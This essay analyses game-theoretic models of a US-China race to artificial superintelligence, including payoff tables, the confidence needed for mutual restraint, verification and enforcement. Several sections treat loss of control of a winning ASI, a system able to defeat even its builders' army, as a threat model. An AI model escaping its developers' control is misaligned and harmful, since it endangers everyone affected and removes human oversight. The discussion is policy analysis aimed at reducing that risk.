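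A state has a decisive advantage only if it controls the AI systems that provide it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for caution at every step. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also identifies control as the unstated assumption behind the race to AGI. Supporters of racing can answer that a long lead would give a state time for safety work, but a government that needs an intelligence explosion to turn a seven-month lead into a lasting one would get that time only after going through the explosion.

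## The case that states would rather hold back together

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume, without defending it, that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what ASI would mean for them and care above all about survival. They argue that a government with these beliefs should see the race itself as a threat to its survival and should prefer that nobody build ASI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute how much the winner would gain, whereas Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who think the gain would be enormous. If ASI brought a modest military edge, much of their argument would fail, but the reason for the race they oppose would disappear too.

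The assumption about military advantage is demanding. Katzke and Futerman point out that ASI would have to increase a state's power suddenly, because a slow rise would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The assumption about survival comes from defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states mainly try to prevent threats to themselves and do not seek to expand. Katzke and Futerman adopt it because supporters of racing usually say the United States must avoid falling under China's power, and do not call for conquest.

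From these assumptions they infer three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country. A state has to get past all three to win. They give no probabilities, but even moderate risks would add up. If a state had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each danger, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

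### Why a rival might attack first

A nuclear power deters attack because it could retaliate even after a surprise strike. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to reduce the incentive for such a strike by prioritising weapons that could survive one. Katzke and Futerman reason that an ASI able to disable those weapons would end this protection. On their account, China or Russia would therefore see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited strike would bring only a limited response.

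Tighter security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research or the finished model, China keeps pace and the United States gains no decisive advantage. If they cannot, China loses hope of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it easier to attack, and it may put off talented researchers.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might still race without a serious risk of war. China might not grasp what ASI could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or China might think its own chance of winning was good enough to leave the American project alone. This would require a very close race, in which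 neither side had a lead it could use to work on safety.

All this makes a safe and exclusive victory look unlikely, but it is less convincing as a prediction of war. An attacker would have to find the project, destroy enough of it to matter, and trust a nuclear-armed victim to limit its response. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, note that the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union had obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and it caught up without attacking American bomb factories. That history fits the dilemma's prediction of spying but not its prediction of attack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the early atomic bomb did not threaten to disarm the Soviet Union permanently.

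A state could attack a rival over ASI even if its fears were mistaken. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) allow that AI may never shift the balance of power dramatically, but argue that the risk of extreme preventive action could rise if America's adversaries merely perceived a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. However, a country could promise this restraint in using AI while still racing to build it. China would then need a way to hold the winner to its word, a problem that Aschenbrenner's proposed deal also raises.

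The risk of a strike on American data centres lowers the American payoff from racing, whether or not China is racing. It does not lower the payoff from mutual restraint, because the strike would come only if the United States was building ASI. The damage would fall mainly on the United States. A shared catastrophe, by contrast, does not affect the comparison of payoffs in Tan's model of a race already under way, because it harms both states whichever goes first.

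### Losing control of the winning system

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the risk must be larger if ASI brings a decisive military advantage than if it doesn't. A system that could defeat any army could, by definition, defeat the army of the state that built it. Such a system would also have to outclass every other country's AI, which is plausible mainly if AI improves very fast, perhaps in an intelligence explosion. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a much stronger successor, with little time to develop new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing money and people away from control research.

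The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood depends on the claim that no state could build a decisive lead slowly. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would see a slow lead coming and would steal the technology or intervene. A supporter of racing who thinks the United States can prevent theft and deter attack could therefore still hope for a slow, careful victory.

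The risk of losing control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a better reason not to start a race than to leave one, because a Chinese ASI that escaped control would threaten Americans even if the United States had stopped racing.

### Power at home

Whoever controlled the winning system, whether one company, the head of the project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and in their 2025 article they ask how Congress could oversee such a group or how courts could enforce rulings against it. An ASI might need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system would require time and public debate that a secret crash programme would not allow.

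This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to win for the sake of liberal democracy. It fits less well into the game because defensive realism ranks outcomes by whether the state survives, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the possibility that the officials who decide whether to race would gain from concentrated power while most citizens lost. The danger of concentrated power may matter less to Beijing, where one party already holds power, although that party could fear a faction with its own ASI. Mutual restraint has to appeal to both governments, so an argument that applies mainly to a democracy is not enough to show that they would both prefer it.

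### Which game the payoff table describes

If racing is this dangerous for the state that does it, a state that is sure its rival will hold back would do the same. In that case R exceeds T, and the game is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs, where "cooperate" means holding back and "defect" means racing.

| | Holds back | Races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
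| Races | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

They do not say whose payoff comes first in each cell. The usual convention, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* follows, is to put the row player's first. Under that convention, if its rival holds back, a state gets 10 for holding back and 0 for racing. If its rival races, it gets 2 for holding back and 1 for racing. Holding back is then the dominant strategy, which makes this a harmony game.

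If the column player's payoff comes first, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, as in the trust dilemma worked out earlier. Katzke and Futerman's text requires this reading, since they write that if one side races, the other does better to race too, and that the game has two Nash equilibria. They must have reversed the usual order of the payoffs or swapped two cells. The mistake affects nothing else in the paper, but a reader who takes the payoffs in the usual order would conclude that the United States should stop racing even if China continued, which they never claim.

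Katzke and Futerman do not derive these numbers from the three dangers. They say their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. A mild preference is enough to make the game a trust dilemma, but a state might then need to be almost 100 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Supporters of a race often object that nobody could check reliably enough that a rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma checking can be "far from perfect", because neither side wants to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating. That is right with the payoffs they intended, because a state would need only 1/9 (about 11 per cent) confidence that its rival had stopped.

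That figure is low because S is barely below P. If S, the payoff for falling under a rival's power, is −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence rises to 101/109, or about 93 per cent. A government that accepted the argument's premise that ASI would give its owner complete dominance might well set S that low.

A numerical example in the same paper supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The example treats those two outcomes as equally bad, so the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the United States builds and 20 per cent if it stops. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with its own survival would build.

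To find the confidence that would change this decision, let disaster be worth 0 and mutual restraint 1. R is 1 and S is 0. T is 0.9, the chance of building safely. P is also 0.9, because the United States is so close that it would finish first even if China were racing. The required confidence is

(0.9 − 0) / ((1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0)) = 0.9.

In the example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. It is only 80 per cent sure, so it races, even though its payoffs are those of a trust dilemma. It prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T), and it prefers a mutual race to holding back alone (P > S). Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might build something that endangers all of humanity. They do not apply it to their later claim about verification.

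The table and the example imply very different views of the race. In the table, joining a race is almost hopeless, bringing a state only a tenth of the way from the worst outcome to the best. In the example, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the race safely. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the worse the consequences of racing are, the more imperfect the verification states will tolerate. This is correct as long as dominance by a rival and loss of control are equally bad. If the chance of building safely fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the required confidence would also fall to 50 per cent. But readers who think the risk is about 10 per cent, or that defeat is far worse than anything else a race could bring, have no reason to accept weak verification.

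A state that requires 90 per cent confidence in its rival's compliance can reach it even if inspectors would miss many violations, provided it already largely trusts the rival. Suppose that the United States begins 80 per cent sure that China will comply, and that inspectors would catch 60 per cent of violations and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, American confidence rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 91 per cent. If the United States begins only 50 per cent sure, the same result raises its confidence to 71 per cent, and inspectors would have to catch about 89 per cent of violations for it to reach 90. How many violations inspectors could catch depends partly on how much each side would have to reveal about its other military systems.

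Two states could each know that the other was rational and still race, because each thought the other was about to. This undermines Katzke and Futerman's further suggestion that such states might need little verification because neither would have a reason to cheat. A record of clean inspections could help each state expect restraint from the other, and Katzke and Futerman do say that the main use of verification might be to build initial trust.

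### Whether an agreement would need enforcement

Some proposals for a ban on ASI include the use of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably be unnecessary. They argue that a state that trusted its rivals to hold back would not want to build ASI, and that the prospect of the conflict that building it would cause "may be enforcement enough".

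The prospect of conflict, however, is itself a threat of punishment. R exceeds T in their account partly because rivals might attack a state that built ASI. If everyone knew that no one would attack, racing alone would look more attractive, and the game could become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that a treaty need not create a new penalty, because states already have cause to fear one, but it does not show that restraint would last without any penalty.

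A penalty can help even where neither side is tempted to cheat. In the example above, suppose a state that builds ASI while its rival holds back can expect to lose 0.3. T falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the required confidence falls from 90 per cent to 69 per cent. The United States, at 80 per cent, would now hold back. The penalty helps by making it worse to race against a rival that would have held back, and it would help most where verification was weak.

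Fear of war is also a weak deterrent if it takes effect only at the last moment. By then the cheating state may be close enough to finishing to take the risk, and its rival may be unsure what it has seen. Katzke and Futerman's case against enforcement is therefore strongest when both states prefer mutual restraint and can see each other's projects early, and it doesn't apply to a state that would rather win the race.

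### Why a close race might favour a truce

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, may reasonably run. If both start at the starting line, each should much prefer to cancel the race.

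Goldstein and Salib's footrace is a good argument against deadlock. Two evenly matched runners do better by calling the race off than by running, so the payoff for mutual restraint (R) exceeds the payoff for mutual racing (P). But if one runner agrees to stay at the line, the other can jog to the finish and collect $50 million. The payoff for racing alone (T) therefore exceeds R, which makes the footrace, as they describe it, a prisoner's dilemma. A truce could still hold if each runner could see the other set off and start in time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman add that it could also hold if winning were itself dangerous.

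Once both parts are included, the required confidence depends on how close the race is. The table uses the earlier scale, where mutual restraint is worth 1 and any disaster is worth 0. Coming second counts as a disaster.

| Chance that the winner builds ASI safely | Certain to win a race | Even chance of winning | One chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 37% |
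| 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A state that is less likely to win the race can accept more doubt about whether its rival will hold back, because racing offers it less protection if the rival cheats. At a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the odds of winning make only a modest difference to how much doubt it can accept. At larger risks, an evenly matched state could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

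Goldstein and Salib also answer the objection that each increase in an AI lead may bring a larger reward than the last, which economists call momentum. A country whose AI is 5 per cent better than its rival's might gain an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better might gain 20 per cent. They reply that near a tie, each further step is worth relatively little, and the rival can cancel it by matching the investment. By the same reasoning, a state with a clear lead has reason to race harder. The argument therefore supports a truce only while the two are close, and by Epoch AI's measure the United States has stayed about seven months ahead on average.

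A truce between unequal rivals is also a problem for the follower. The table gives mutual restraint the same value for both sides, but a halt that preserved an American lead would be worth less to China than to the United States. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) now argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

Goldstein and Salib's 2025 proposal would avoid this by giving both countries the best AI at the same time. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run a joint laboratory, and the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Neither country would have to fear a sudden leap by the other, so neither would have a motive for an early war. The laboratory would have to remain the most advanced in the world, and each country would have to be sure that the other had no better one in secret. Goldstein and Salib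 cite as a precedent the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear forces, but they admit that those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their plan addresses the fear of domination more than the risk of losing control of AI, since the joint laboratory would keep building the most powerful systems it could.

### Other routes to the stag hunt

Some writers describe AI as a stag hunt without assuming a decisive advantage. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say that in a true race the competitors want something that only one of them can have and that neither can keep from the other. AI models don't fit this definition, because one country's use of a model does not prevent another's. OpenAI could also shut out Chinese users, although anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models. In Babic and Wong's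 version, the stag is partly the profit from developing AI together and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also argue that the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running.

In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, states cooperate on trade and regulation while both keep building AI, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's they cooperate by not building ASI. Babic and Wong also identify the game by the kind of good at stake, but the order of the payoffs is what defines a stag hunt. Two countries can use the same model at once, but they cannot both have military superiority over each other. If ASI would bring decisive superiority, states would still be tempted to build it first, even though models are easy to share. If it would not, Babic and Wong's account is plausible, but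 the ban that Katzke and Futerman want loses much of its purpose.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. However, a state can choose only its own restraint, and in a trust dilemma it still needs enough confidence that the other will hold back too. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit, which could provide that confidence. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states explicitly that restraint makes sense only if each side has sufficient confidence that the other is constrained too. Wagman does not expect the two governments to trust each other, and looks for that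 confidence in shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### If a state wants dominance

Katzke and Futerman assume throughout their reasoning about payoffs that states want security. On the scale above, a government that only wants to be safe gains nothing from victory that mutual restraint would not give it, so T cannot exceed 1. A government that wants to dominate others values victory more highly. If it has a 90 per cent chance of building ASI safely and values victory at more than 1.11 times mutual restraint, it will race against a rival that holds back. If its chance is 50 per cent, victory has to be worth more than twice as much as mutual restraint.

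A large enough danger can thus restrain even an ambitious state, so the argument doesn't strictly require states to be purely defensive. But when the danger is small, a little ambition is enough to defeat the argument. If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of building safely is 90 per cent, T is 1.35. A state with an even chance of winning then has a P of about 0.68 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. If its chance of winning is 80 per cent, P is 1.08, and it would rather both sides race than both stop.

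A state that sincerely prefers mutual restraint would still have to race if its rival would race whatever it did. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe the United States is in this position with China. They write that the Chinese Communist Party is pursuing goals fundamentally at odds with American ones, including a planned invasion of Taiwan, and that it favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements.

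Their argument, which the National Institute for Public Policy also published (NIPP 2026), gives a second motive, which is that China knows it is behind in several critical areas, especially foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. Unlike the first motive, this one favors mutual restraint, because a state that expects to lose a race has a good reason to want both sides to stop, and to keep to an agreement if cheating would restart the race. The argument depends on the claim that China could cheat undetected to show that it prefers cheating while its rival holds back (T) to mutual restraint (R), so at least part of the dispute is about verification. Taiwan is better evidence about Chinese aims, but a government can want a particular territory without wanting to risk its survival for world dominance.

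Chinese officials could raise the same doubt about the United States. The White House's *AI Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Dominance here may refer more to markets and technical standards than to military power, and Katzke and Futerman note that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to ASI. But a government that feels secure only when it is dominant does not fit their assumption, because a rival's promise to hold back would not make it dominant.

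When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as a problem of assurance. It is one if the United States would pause once it was sure that China would too, but Vance did not say whether it would. A government in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answer, and it would keep racing even if China stopped.

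## The case that the game depends on the size of the risk and the prize

Vance's answer doesn't show whether his government is in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Deciding which requires some view of how dangerous AI is and how much the winner would gain. Three recent models treat both as unknowns, and in all three a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the danger is large enough relative to the prize. The models differ in how large the danger must be and in what a state gives up by holding back.

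### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues imagine two identical countries that choose once, at the same moment, between a careful AGI programme and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both pay a cost, c, which covers misuse of AI, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The four payoffs are

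R = (A + B) / 2

T = (1 − x) × A + x × B − c

P = (A + B) / 2 − c

S = x × A + (1 − x) × B − c.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has one chance in four of coming first.

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Trust dilemma |

A country that races while its rival holds back raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. First place is worth 8 more than second, so racing brings a gain of 2 before subtracting its cost, c. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where x is the chance that the country holding back comes first, and A and B are the values of first and second place. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

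The required confidence follows from the same two quantities. P exceeds S by exactly the gain from racing, because a country that drops out of a race loses its better odds and escapes none of the cost. R exceeds T by c minus the gain. Adding the two differences leaves c, so

required confidence = (0.5 − x) × (A − B) / c.

The required confidence is close to 100 per cent when c is just above 2, two-thirds when c = 3, and 10 per cent when c = 20. Abraham and colleagues write that once c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint is "as stable as mutual acceleration". That is true in the sense that neither side would then depart from either outcome unilaterally. But a country with no idea what its rival will do should still race until c reaches 4, twice the gain, because the required confidence stays above one half until then.

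Factors other than danger can change the game. If the country that came second could expect 6 instead of 2, the gain from racing would halve, and with c = 3 the required confidence would drop from 67 to 33 per cent. Anything that made haste less useful would raise x and have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a country in a hurry might cause small accidents and then be slowed by a public backlash. If this made the careful country more likely to come first, the game would become harmony. The same would happen if followers gained more from AGI than the country that paid to develop it.

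Restraint in this model is a slower road to AGI. Two careful countries still compete, and one of them still ends up with 10 and the other with 2. A government that regards second place as ruinous would therefore get little comfort from an agreement of this kind, however well both sides kept to it. (Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version of the game, in which the returns from weaker AI along the way matter too.)

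### A catastrophe that cancels the prize

In the RAND model, the winner collects A and then loses c. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody collects anything. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, therefore treats victory and catastrophe as mutually exclusive outcomes.

The post replies to Hunter Ash, who opposes slowing AI down. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while people who fear AGI see building it as equivalent to firing it. Ash added that if a rival secretly built an AGI that did what its makers wanted, a country that had held back could not retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

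The post sets the payoff at 0 if neither side builds ASI. If someone does, the first system escapes control with probability p, and both sides then get −D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is negative. Each side has an even chance of winning if both race. This gives

R = 0

T = (1 − p) × W − p × D

P = (1 − p) × (W + L) / 2 − p × D

S = (1 − p) × L − p × D.

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, when

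p > W / (W + D).

Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma at a risk of 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the game becomes one at 1 per cent.

L does not appear in this threshold because neither T nor R includes a defeat. The fear of losing, however strong, therefore cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post correctly argues against Ash. But a greater fear of losing does raise the required confidence, because a state that holds back alone is sure to lose the race, while a state that joins it loses only half the time. Take W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.2, so that T is 0.8 − 1.8, or −1. If L is −1, P is −1.8 and S is −2.6, and the required confidence is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent. If L is −5, P is −3.4 and S is −5.8, and the required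 confidence rises to 2.4/3.4, or 71 per cent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Game | Required confidence if L = −1 | Required confidence if L = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 12% | Trust dilemma | 81% | 93% |
| 20% | Trust dilemma | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | Trust dilemma | 11% | 27% |

Ash's story of a rival building in secret is therefore a good argument for strict verification, but not for the claim that a state should race whatever its rival does. According to the post, an agreement becomes feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, once the risk passes the threshold. But at a risk of 12 per cent, a state that dreads defeat would have to be 93 per cent sure that its rival was also holding back. Few governments are ever that sure about an adversary's secret programmes.

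A reader of the post raised a different objection, that victory may be worth far more than the post assumes, because getting ASI soon could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government officials mostly don't think about life extension when making these decisions. If they started to, W would rise. With W and D both at 9, the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

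Whether there is any dilemma at low risk also depends on how the gain from winning compares with the loss from defeat. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and L is only −0.5, perhaps because the winner would share some of the benefits. If the risk is below 2.7 per cent, both states expect to do better when both race than when both hold back, so the game is a deadlock. Between 2.7 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent in a trust dilemma.

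### When one state is ahead

Both of these models treat the rivals as equals. Edward Roussel and six colleagues drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), that model represented hostility as a number between 0 and 1, called enmity, which measured how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At 1 the two were equally bad, so a team with maximum enmity could not regard a disaster as worse than losing to its rival.

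Roussel and colleagues remove this limit. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be any size. A state either pauses, which makes its own system perfectly safe, or races, which creates a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

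Racing also improves a state's odds. The size of the improvement depends on σ (the Greek letter sigma), which measures how much luck there is in who wins. With σ at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. Two equal states start at one to one, so the racer's odds become 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82 per cent. The pausing state keeps the other 18 per cent. If W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the payoffs for equal rivals are

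R = 0.5

T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), or about 0.695 − 0.123 × C

P = 0.425 − 0.15 × C

S = 0.182 − 0.123 × C.

R exceeds T once C reaches about 1.6, and S exceeds P once C reaches about 8.9. Below 1.6 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues include in a "world" they call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 it is a trust dilemma (the Trust world), and above 8.9 it is harmony (the Safe Harmony world). In the middle range, the required confidence falls from 79 per cent when C is 2 to 48 per cent when C is 3 and 20 per cent when C is 5.

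A smaller prize lowers both limits. With W at 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also lowers them, because racing then gives less of an advantage. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the limits are about 0.8 and 2.2.

Harmony appears here because a state that holds back against a racing rival still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Holding back therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. A state that finds catastrophe bad enough will accept a lower chance of winning in return for that reduction.

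In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, someone always builds ASI, even if both states pause, so a "pausing" state is one that develops ASI with perfect care. This is odd, because they present their results as a case for a moratorium on ASI and describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build it.

The results change if holding back means building nothing. Suppose two states that both stop still get 0.5 each, but a state that stops alone is certain to lose. T is then 0.85 − 0.15 × C and S is −0.15 × C. The game is a prisoner's dilemma until C reaches 2.3, and it never becomes harmony. With C at 5, a state must be 52 per cent confident that the other will hold back, instead of 20 per cent. The model is therefore better evidence for a joint slowdown than for a ban.

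### The careful leader and the reckless laggard

A state with a lead of 0.2 in the model's units would win 88 per cent of the time if both states worked at the same pace. With this lead, and with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard holds back | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

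The leader does better by holding back, whatever the laggard does. It will probably win anyway, so most of the danger comes from its own haste, and if it holds back while the laggard races, it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. Against a careful leader, racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. So the leader holds back and the laggard races, a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. At this gap, it occurs when C is between about 1.35 and 3.6. Both states race when C is lower and hold back when it is higher.

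At this gap there is no trust dilemma at any value of C. The thresholds imply that the trust dilemma disappears once the leader's chance of winning at equal pace passes about 79 per cent. Assurance then helps neither side, because the laggard already knows that the leader will hold back, which is why it gains by racing. To change the laggard's mind, someone would have to make mutual restraint worth more to it than a 12 per cent chance of winning. If the loser of a safe contest got 0.3 instead of nothing, the laggard would stop racing once C passed 2.2 instead of 3.6. The laggard might also prefer a real ban to a careful contest that it expects to lose. If it valued a ban at 0.5, it would hold back once C passed 2.3.

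It is hard to say whether the United States and China are in this position, because the gap in the model combines computing power, research progress and economic output and has no defined unit. No one can therefore convert a seven-month lead into a value for the gap.

Models differ on whether a leader's caution makes the world safer. In the example above, caution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader adopts domestic limits on risk while the follower keeps racing. These limits lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one.

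A laggard may also race only to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China too. In one equilibrium, the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower races until it draws level, and then both go slowly. The leader accepts losing its lead because it expects the follower to stop racing. In their numerical example, if the follower would never stop, racing at once is worth slightly more to the leader (0.3448) than slowing down (0.3396), which is enough to make the leader race. Until the follower catches up, its behaviour doesn't show whether it will stop.

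### Who suffers the catastrophe, and who adds to it

In all of these models, a catastrophe hurts the state that held back as much as the state that raced. The trust dilemma in the RAND model depends on this. Suppose instead that c falls only on countries that race. With the numbers used above, S is then always 4. If c is 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, T is 5 and P is 3, so holding back is better whether the rival holds back (6 rather than 5) or races (4 rather than 3). The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony when c passes 2, with no trust dilemma in between.

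Some real dangers, such as loss of control, would threaten everyone, while others, such as a strike on data centres or a coup, would fall mainly on the state that raced. In the RAND model, both kinds lower the required confidence, but shared dangers lower it more slowly and never to zero. Shared dangers can lower it to zero only if a state makes the catastrophe less likely by dropping out, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

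In the RAND model, one racing country also creates the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits and note that the game would change if a second racer increased the danger. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 3, as before. If a second racer lowers it by 1 more, P falls from 3 to 2, and the required confidence falls from 67 to 50 per cent. If the second racer lowers it by more than 2, P drops below S and the game becomes harmony. If one racer lowers each payoff by only 1 but two together lower it by 4, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2. This is Chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other gives way. Abraham and colleagues dismiss Chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but changing this one assumption is enough to produce it.

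The LessWrong post assumes that the first ASI either defeats all later ones or prevents anyone from building them, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Its author accepts that if a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, the game could be harmony over much of the range. Suppose that two racing states both finish, and that each system has a separate chance p of escaping control. With W = 1, D = 9 and L = −1, the game is then a trust dilemma only when p is between 10 and 11 per cent. Above 11 per cent, a state should hold back even if its rival is racing. If L is −5, the trust dilemma lasts until p reaches 43 per cent, so a government that dreads defeat will join a race even though it knows that joining makes the race more dangerous.

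In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced company has run ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger until it takes the lead. The model still has three ranges of risk. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. If the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5 per unit of time, constant racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, lasting restraint remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

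The lowest range, where the rate is below 0.5, is a deadlock because both companies earn more if they both race than if they both go slowly. This version has no prisoner's dilemma because each company sees the other's speed and can respond at once, so neither has time to profit from breaking an understanding.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) models a race in which every racer adds its own danger. The model follows three American-style AI companies through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopted the limit, it would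 achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

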